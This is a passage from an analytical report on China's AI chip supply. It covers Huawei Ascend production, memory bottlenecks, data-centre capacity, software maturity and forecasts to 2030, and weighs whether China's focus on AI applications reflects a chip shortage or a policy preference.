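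Poor yield makes Chinese chips expensive, but it does not seem to be what limits their number. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to process about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. All 1.5 million of Huawei's AI chips would take 48,000 wafers at 31 chips per wafer, less than a month of that capacity, or about 65,000 at the 26% yield. SMIC uses much of its capacity for phone processors, which are smaller and more profitable, but it could switch some of it to AI chips. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has reportedly begun 7-nanometre production too, with Huawei's help (heise online, *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*).

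### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is the tighter limit on China's chip production. South Korean and American companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, before US export controls on them took effect, and Huawei has been using up that stockpile.

| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
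| Ascend 910C | Foreign stacks from the stockpile or smugglers | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and a third depend on foreign stacks. The smuggling figures are speculative, since Epoch inferred them from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors. The total is better supported, because The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million.

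Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on two Chinese producers, the large memory maker CXMT and the much smaller XMC. Heffernan says CXMT has begun making small amounts of HBM3E, the type of high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis expects the number of wafers CXMT starts each month for high-bandwidth memory to rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to about 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

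That growth would shift the bottleneck from memory to processors. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and that Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia about 200 times the total computing power that Huawei could produce with Chinese memory alone. By 2028 the memory gap would fall to 11 times, but Nvidia's chips would have improved enough to do nine times as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei's, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. Huawei could therefore close the whole memory gap and still be far behind because its processors are slower.

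### Joining many weak chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable rack links 72. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware) reports SemiAnalysis's comparison of the two.

| | Nvidia GB200 rack | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
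|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 |
| 16-bit calculations per second | 180 × 10^15 | 300 × 10^15 |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 terabytes per second | 1,229 terabytes per second |
| Power | 145 kilowatts | 559 kilowatts |

The Huawei system is 1.7 times as fast and uses 3.9 times as much electricity, so each calculation takes 2.3 times as much energy. That is affordable in China. At $56 per megawatt-hour, a price that some Chinese regions reached in 2025, the system's electricity costs about $274,000 a year. If the chips cost $20,000 each, as Epoch guesses for the 950DT, the 384 of them cost $7.7 million, 28 times as much. The strategy's main drawback is the number of chips it uses, since Huawei needs 384 to beat a system with 72 and is short of memory for all of them.

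Larger systems are also harder to connect. In Nvidia's rack, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's next system joins up to 8,192 chips, too many for Huawei to give every pair a full-speed link. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, so data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. The system works well if the software keeps heavy traffic between nearby chips. It should suit Chinese models that activate only a small part of their parameters at a time, because the messages between chips are mostly tiny. Huawei hasn't published the figures outsiders would need to judge how often this works in practice.

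### Horinger

Horinger, a Huawei data-centre campus near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is the clearest evidence of the combined capacity of Huawei's chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated its capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch, which had no official figures, measured the campus's cooling equipment in satellite photographs and estimated power use from how much heat the equipment could remove. Epoch then used Huawei's sales to estimate that the campus held about 105,000 of the 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. It used the campus's electrical substation and backup generators as two rough checks on the power estimate. Even if these estimates were wrong by a good deal, the campus would still be far smaller than Colossus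 2, which is 14 times as large.

The campus is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 19,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, and projects 141,000 for early 2028. A sister site in Wuhu should reach about 151,000 at the end of 2027. But Epoch AI also found that the record for the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continues and Horinger grows as projected, the record will grow about sixfold between August 2026 and early 2028, while Horinger will grow by three-quarters and fall from 7% of the record to about 2%.

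Electricity does not limit the site. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of power as Chinese ones, so a Chinese data centre using domestic chips gets about 40% of the compute an American one would get from the same supply. China has enough spare power to make up for that, but not enough chips. Heffernan estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 will need at most a tenth of the country's data-centre capacity by the end of this year.

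### Software, and which models Chinese chips have trained

Programmers use Nvidia's chips through software called CUDA, which Nvidia and its customers have improved for many years. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. How well software uses a chip can matter more than the chip itself. SemiAnalysis ran a model on the same Nvidia rack with two programs for serving users, and one produced almost five times as much text per second as the other.

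Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. These problems do the most harm in training, when thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and one fault can interrupt them all. In mid-2025 RAND knew of fewer than ten models trained on Huawei's hardware. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but, according to Epoch, could not complete a single training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

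Since then Chinese chips have become common for running models but remain unusual for training them. DeepSeek said it had optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend, and Huawei said its 950 systems would support it. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had played some part in V4, as Cunningham recounts in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. DeepSeek is planning a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of the 950DT, mainly to run its models, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Outlook Business. Those chips would equal about 81,000 H100s, as many as Horinger has now, and would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make this year. Kimi K3, by contrast, was trained on Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to the White House.

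The main claim to have trained a large model on Chinese chips comes from the delivery company Meituan, which says it used 50,000 of them to train a model with a trillion parameters. That many chips could do the necessary computation. If they were as fast as the 910C and spent 30% of their time on useful work, they would do about 10^24 calculations a day. Even the largest training run of any Chinese model released by October, at roughly 2 × 10^25 calculations, would take them about three weeks. Meituan would still have had to overcome the kind of trouble that defeated DeepSeek, and outsiders can't easily check whether it did.

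Huawei's software may now improve quickly. Nvidia's advantage came partly from demanding customers who found its faults, and Chinese laboratories have strong reasons to do the same for Huawei because they can get few other chips. Beijing has added to the pressure by telling new data centres that receive state money to use only domestic chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Heffernan. Still, Epoch expects Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training, whenever they can get them, for at least the next few years.

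### Forecasts to 2030

Forecasts of Chinese output differ mostly because each starts from a different scarce input.

| Forecaster | What it covers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Huawei in 2028, with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 1 million |
| Epoch AI | Huawei in 2028, with ten times as much smuggled memory as Chinese | About 11 million |
| Epoch AI | Huawei in 2030, on optimistic assumptions | 12 to 18 million |
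| Institute for Progress | All Chinese-designed chips in use in 2027 | About 3 million |

The last figure follows from the institute's forecast, reported by ServerNews, that China will have 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, about 65% of it on American-designed chips. That total builds up over several years, so it does not contradict Epoch's much lower yearly numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations, which is very sceptical about Huawei, estimated that China could not make enough chips of its own to match 3 million H200s until 2028 or 2029. If the Council meant yearly output, its estimate was more optimistic than Epoch's first case.

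Estimates based on factory capacity can be even more optimistic. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027. If a quarter of those went to the Ascend 950, the yields above would allow about 7 million chips that year, equivalent to nearly 4 million H100s. Tom's Hardware reports Chinese plans for as many as half a million advanced wafers a month by 2030. Without memory, though, most of the extra chips would be of little use for large models.

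Epoch's case for 2028 probably understates what China will make, because it leaves out smuggled memory, the slower memory in the 950PR and every designer except Huawei. Chips with those two kinds of memory make up most of Huawei's output today. Epoch puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing production at about 80%, which would bring this year's Chinese total, including other designers, to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. IDC's unit shares suggest a smaller share for Huawei and a total nearer 1.5 million. Either total is well below a tenth of what Nvidia makes.

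Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company could not meet demand for its AI chips even within China and so had no plans for a full-scale expansion abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

Epoch expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, slightly more than doubling each year. At that pace, Nvidia would make about 430 million in 2030. Huawei's 12 to 18 million would then be 3% to 4% of Nvidia's output, the same share as now, even though Huawei would have multiplied its production 14 to 20 times. If Nvidia's output instead stopped growing in 2028, Huawei's would be 12% to 18% of it in 2030.

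The outcome may fall somewhere in between, since a slump in AI investment or a shortage of power could slow American purchases. Nvidia's output is also an imperfect measure of American compute, because about a quarter of new AI compute goes to other countries and American companies such as Google also design their own chips. Neither adjustment comes close to closing the gap.

China would still gain a great deal of compute in absolute terms. One year's production of 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would be five to seven times all the compute Chinese companies had at the end of 2025, including what they rented abroad.

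### Stacking chips after 2030

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack and bond two or more layers of processor, which fits more transistors into the same area of chip without finer printing. It calls the technique LogicFolding and hopes to use it to reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. It is starting with phone chips, and says that its first stacked one, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41% less power.

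AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. A two-layer chip works only if both layers do, so the yields multiply. Based on Epoch's figures, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only around 1% of two-layer AI chips made from 800-square-millimetre dies. AI chips also give off far more heat, which escapes less easily from a stack. Huawei does not plan to use stacking in its Ascend AI chips until 2030.

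China has advantages in stacking chips. It is a leader in assembling and packaging chips, according to the Berlin research institute MERICS, and it can still import most of the machines for bonding two layers. It seems to be buying them, as China's share of sales at Besi, the Dutch company that leads in one important type of bonding machine, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But US controls cover some of the equipment that Huawei would need to improve yields and add a third layer. Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chips in 2028, made on a 1.6-nanometre process that SMIC lacks the machines to match.

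## Whether China's emphasis is a choice or a constraint

Chinese companies will probably be short of advanced chips for the rest of the decade. If that shortage is why China emphasises application, we would expect the emphasis to have begun with the export controls and companies to use any extra compute for frontier models. If Beijing simply prefers application, we would expect the emphasis to predate the controls and extra compute to go mostly to factories, hospitals and offices.

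People who discuss AI Plus often assume that China emphasises wider use by choice. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* summarises a panel whose members broadly agreed that the programme deliberately plays down frontier AI and treats AI as a way to raise productivity across the economy.

A chip shortage does not obviously explain an emphasis on wide use. RAND's reasoning about export controls implies that China would release a few good models and struggle to spread them. A shortage could explain an emphasis on uses that need little compute, such as inspection cameras, but not a plan to have AI agents almost everywhere by 2030.

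### The emphasis is older than the controls

The State Council's 2017 plan already expected about ten times as much from other industries' use of AI as from the AI industry itself. Washington first barred Huawei from buying advanced components in 2019 (Lim, 2025, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*), and the broader chip controls came in 2022.

Chinese companies had the same habit long before that. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* that for many years they had left invention to others and made money from applications. He blamed old habits and the country's stage of economic growth, and said Chinese companies lacked confidence and the ability to organise talented people, not capital. His account is useful evidence because he had good reason to blame the chip controls, which he complained about in the same interview.

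The controls did change China's approach to chips. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, the Harvard Kennedy School research fellow says domestic suppliers had less than 10% of the Chinese AI chip market before the 2022 controls and nearly 50% three years later. Chan told the House committee that China had already set out in 2014 to lead in all the main parts of the semiconductor industry by 2030, but he thinks American restrictions made self-sufficiency urgent.

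The timing therefore suggests that the chip controls did not create China's emphasis on application, though they may have strengthened it. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles since 2017, depending on how strong the leadership thinks the country's technology and economy are. Beijing issued its AI Plus targets three years into the controls, and might have written them differently if it had felt sure of leading at the frontier.

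### What companies do with more compute

Chinese laboratories that can get more compute seem to use it to train bigger models. Moonshot did so if the White House is right that it trained Kimi K3 on Blackwell chips in Thailand. Alibaba has far more money than Moonshot, and in September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it planned to train a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*. Alibaba's largest model at the time had 2.4 trillion. The company said separately that Qwen 4 was already in training and that it expected the Qwen 4.5 and 5 series to reach the planned size. Wu said his goal was artificial superintelligence and that the Qwen team had made progress on models that find their own weaknesses and design experiments to fix them.

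This suggests that Alibaba hasn't settled for applying AI. But parameter count is a poor guide to training compute, since Chinese models activate only a small part of their parameters at a time. Wu also said that demand for AI far exceeds what the industry can supply, so serving customers could take up many of Alibaba's new chips.

Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Qwen, described this problem at a Beijing conference in January, in remarks translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He said American companies put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of models, while his team used "the vast majority" of its compute to meet commitments to customers.

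Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 80,000 of them to serve customers. If it gets 20,000 more and gives them all to researchers, its research compute doubles. If it uses 80% of the new chips to serve customers, research compute rises by only 20%. Even a company that badly wants to reach the frontier might use most of its new chips for applications, because customers pay for those. We would need to see how Chinese companies divide their new chips to know what they prefer, and they don't publish that.

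Chinese technology companies' purchases of Nvidia chips show only that they want the chips. Large companies were increasingly buying export-controlled B300s directly instead of through intermediaries, according to a June report in the Chinese press listed in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

DeepSeek is a better test of what a company does with more money, since it has few other businesses to support. In 2024 Liang said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This summer the company nevertheless raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in its first outside funding round. Liang put in 20 billion and the state's AI investment fund only 1 billion, according to the newsletter Sinocism (2026). *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li,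 2026) reports that DeepSeek's managers told potential investors that groundbreaking research would come before short-term commercial products.

A leaked record of Liang's meeting with investors gives more detail, though DeepSeek has not confirmed it and Bloomberg could not verify it. Fan and Li write that Liang paused the next funding round partly because the online reports frustrated him, which suggests that at least some of the record is genuine.

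In the version published by The Low Down, an Asian business newsletter, Liang named obstacles that more chips would not remove. He said DeepSeek lacked high-quality labelled data, which people have to prepare, and that half of its core researchers were working on this. He thought the work needed time more than money or chips. He also complained that far too many Chinese companies were building foundation models, which spread resources thin, and expected only three or four to keep competing seriously. If he is right, mergers or failures could give each survivor more compute even if China got no more chips.

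### Beijing and the laboratories

Beijing's reluctance to admit Nvidia's H200s is the clearest evidence that China's chip shortage is partly Beijing's choice. But it made that choice to become self-reliant, not to favor wider use of AI. Keeping out 600,000 H200s leaves less compute for chatbots and agents as well as for training, so a government that cared only about spreading AI quickly would have let them in.

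Huawei, which sells the main alternative to Nvidia's chips, naturally supports this policy. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the party newspaper People's Daily in June 2025 that China could overcome the American restrictions through its electricity supply, telecoms networks and adoption of AI, according to Caixin Global (2025). He thought AI would develop over decades or even centuries, and that industry knowledge mattered as well as algorithms and chips.

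In the same interview, Ren also said that without basic research "we'll never catch up with the U.S." (translated in Schneider's *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, 2025), so his remark is not simply a case for application over invention. He evidently wanted China to catch up. More recently, Huawei's top scientist, Liao, argued that "each side has to build its own complete manufacturing and supply capabilities" to survive (The Star, *Huawei’s top scientist warns of chip limit Nvidia will soon face*, 2026).

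The laboratories go along with Beijing on chips, but their own goal is usually general intelligence. According to the leaked record, Huawei allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, and Liang bought them mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. He reportedly added that his larger competitors needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* concludes from the record that he wants to put most of the company's resources into finding the limits of machine intelligence. He expects consumer and business products to be trivial to make after that.

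At the January conference, the moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within three to five years. Justin Lin answered 20% and called that "already very optimistic", though Liu's CNN report, *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes him as saying "below 20 percent". Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap with American models might be widening, and that China's success with open models can mislead people because the best American models are closed. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought the probability was quite high.

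These people answered candidly, although their employers would benefit from optimism. They disagreed about the odds, but none of them said that leading in models was the wrong goal. Yao thought China needed better lithography machines, better software for its chips, and business customers more willing to pay. He thought researchers' willingness to take risks mattered even more, since in his view Chinese teams quickly copy a method once someone has proved it works but hesitate to try one that might fail.

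### Industry and finance

In a working paper from April, Chen and Meg Rithmire, a professor at Harvard Business School, argue that the aims of governments and laboratories may matter less than the economies they work in. According to the HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, they trace the American approach to a service economy, private capital and a fixation on AGI. Americans therefore treat AI mostly as a tool for mental work, while China applies it where it already has scale, in factories, robotics and logistics.

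Rithmire and Chen call China an "investor-state", meaning that the government buys shares in companies as well as regulating them. It does this through more than 2,000 funds, and local officials quickly turn national targets into local ones. Liuzhou's city government, for example, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into the local car industry. UBTECH's plant there reportedly made its first Walker S2 humanoid in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

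This explanation fits RAND's survey of companies better than a chip shortage does. Chinese developers are twice as likely as American ones to serve manufacturing, and China has far more manufacturing to serve. The UBTECH case is weaker support because it shows that a city can get robots built, but Chen himself says humanoid robots still need much better models before they can work well on a production line. By early 2026, state-linked organisations accounted for nearly 25% of China's registered generative AI services, so most had no such link.

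Chen, a leading defender of the view that China has a diffusion strategy, calls progress in frontier models "arguably the most important upstream variable", though he thinks good models don't spread by themselves. So even he wouldn't expect China to ignore the frontier.

Competition between companies also spreads AI, sometimes against Beijing's wishes. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its main model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. David Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that China's rise in AI owes as much to market forces as to the state, and that more than 30 provincial governments are backing rival companies. Export controls don't easily explain this price war, because a chip shortage should push prices up. It looks more like the ones China has had in solar panels and electric cars.

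Chan thinks that shortage and policy both matter, and his testimony is more useful if each part of China's approach is considered separately. He attributes the drive for efficient models largely to necessity, and notes that American companies also compress their models but depend on compression less. Chinese policymakers favour robots and vehicles because the country already makes the batteries, sensors and motors these need. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which wins them users but earns less than selling access.

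The evidence on timing and on how companies use compute fits this division quite well. If it is right, more chips would change how Chinese companies build models much more than how many of them work on robots.

### Dan Wang's change of mind

In the essay in The Freedom Frequency, the writer Dan Wang described compute as China's one giant constraint, a view he no longer holds. Wang calls China an engineering state, good at building large things fast, and the United States a lawyerly society, which protects inventors and their wealth. He used to think China was better placed in the long run, partly because of its electricity supply. Since 2020 China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity and the United States roughly 200.

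In November 2026 Wang wrote that China's weaknesses had "grown daunting too". The gap in compute is still widening, and Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips also hinder the laboratories. Their leaders know what the state did to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in 2020, and work in an economy with high unemployment and weak consumer spending.

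In Wang's current view, the chip shortage is more serious but less decisive, because several of these problems would remain if it ended. The argument about fear is the hardest to check. Liang and Wu both talk openly about building AI far more advanced than today's. Frightened executives might avoid such talk, but an entrepreneur could be bold about technology and still careful about politics.

Wang also mentions Chinese researchers who see factories and robots as a way to reach the frontier, because they believe that combining AI with robots is a better route to general intelligence than concentrating on models. Wang doesn't know whether they are right. Liang apparently thinks they have the order wrong. According to the leaked record, he called models of the physical world irrelevant to higher intelligence and expects AI that improves itself to solve robotics later.

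### The same question about the United States

American companies' emphasis on the frontier may also be a result of circumstances. They have about seven times as much compute as Chinese companies and much more capital, so they can run experiments even if most of them fail. Justin Lin said that rich laboratories waste chips on things that turn out not to be useful and have little incentive to design their software and hardware together. Liang similarly said, in leaked remarks, that American companies don't learn to cut costs because they don't have to. Both men compete with those companies, but their reasoning is the same as in the argument that Chinese efficiency comes from scarcity.

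Different incentives also explain why most of the best American models are closed. A company in the lead can charge a high price for access, and according to Chan, such commercial incentives make American laboratories less motivated to publish strong models. If Moonshot took a clear lead, it might well stop publishing its best weights, and an American company that fell far behind might start publishing its own.

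JPMorganChase sees both countries' approaches as expressions of national character, with Americans committed to sophisticated systems and services and the Chinese to practical, manufactured things. That describes the pattern but explains little. CSIS gives a more specific explanation based on funding. American investment depends heavily on the expectation that AI will raise productivity. If the gains don't appear, investors will have less reason to fund ever larger models, and American companies will have to focus more on what customers can use now. Chinese industrial policy builds factories but holds down the market value of firms, so Chinese companies have less money to invest in frontier models, whatever their leaders believe.

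Belief in AGI matters too, though it doesn't distinguish the two countries very well. DeepSeek, like some American laboratories, aims to build AGI, and its founder funded the company with money from his own hedge fund. The largest difference is how much capital and compute companies pursuing AGI can get.

### Three cases

The explanations are easier to compare when each one has to predict what would happen if the supply of chips changed.

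| | If the shortage explains China's emphasis | If Beijing's preferences do | If industry and finance do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US relaxes its controls | Laboratories train larger models and the gap narrows | Beijing limits imports, or steers the chips towards applications | Factories remain the main market, and office use grows too |
| The US tightens its controls | Fewer large models and more small ones | The same targets, with more money for Chinese chips | Little change in factories |
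| Chinese chips become much better | Chinese companies compete at the frontier | AI spreads faster at home, and Beijing drops its limits | Cheap AI services and robots, price wars and more exports |

Washington has already tried a small version of the first case by allowing H200 sales. Chinese companies asked for the chips, as the shortage explanation predicts, but Beijing held most of them back, which the explanation does not predict. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong equal about a quarter of the compute Chinese companies had at the end of 2025. If Beijing let them in and companies divided their compute among uses as before, the earlier formula suggests their lag would shrink by about a month, assuming effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The United States would have to relax its rules much further, and Beijing would have to cooperate, before anyone could see whether more chips change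 China's emphasis.

Tighter controls would hurt research most if companies serve their customers first. The company that uses 80,000 of its 100,000 chips to serve customers would have none left for research if it lost a fifth of its chips. It could serve fewer customers instead, as Moonshot did when it stopped taking subscribers. Either way, Chinese companies would have more reason to use small models, and China's emphasis on factories would look stronger even if officials in Beijing had not changed their views.

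Chan thinks that export controls slow Chinese AI now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term, because they push laboratories to work with Huawei and Cambricon. On Brookings' podcast, he and Edelman discussed similar incentives for Beijing to build its own supply chain and for companies to cut the cost of computing. Chen argues that China might then export a complete package of Chinese chips, models and applications to poorer countries, where price matters most.

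Much better Chinese chips would provide the best test of whether a chip shortage explains China's emphasis, because Beijing would no longer have to choose between self-reliance and compute. If companies then put most of the new chips into frontier training, the shortage would largely explain their earlier emphasis. Alibaba plans to mass-produce its V900 chip in early 2027 and says that a single cluster could connect up to 500,000 of them to train and run frontier models. Liang still expects the United States to keep its lead in capability for now, while China makes AI output cheaply for the world, as it has done with many manufactured goods.

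Chen expects robots to follow the same path as solar panels and electric cars, with falling prices, too many factories and a surge in exports, if companies solve the technical problems in the next five to ten years. Solving them requires models that can judge distance and movement in real time, so better chips would help robot makers partly by helping the laboratories that train those models. But if Yao is right that researchers are reluctant to take risks, China could have all the chips it needs and still wait for someone else to invent the next method.
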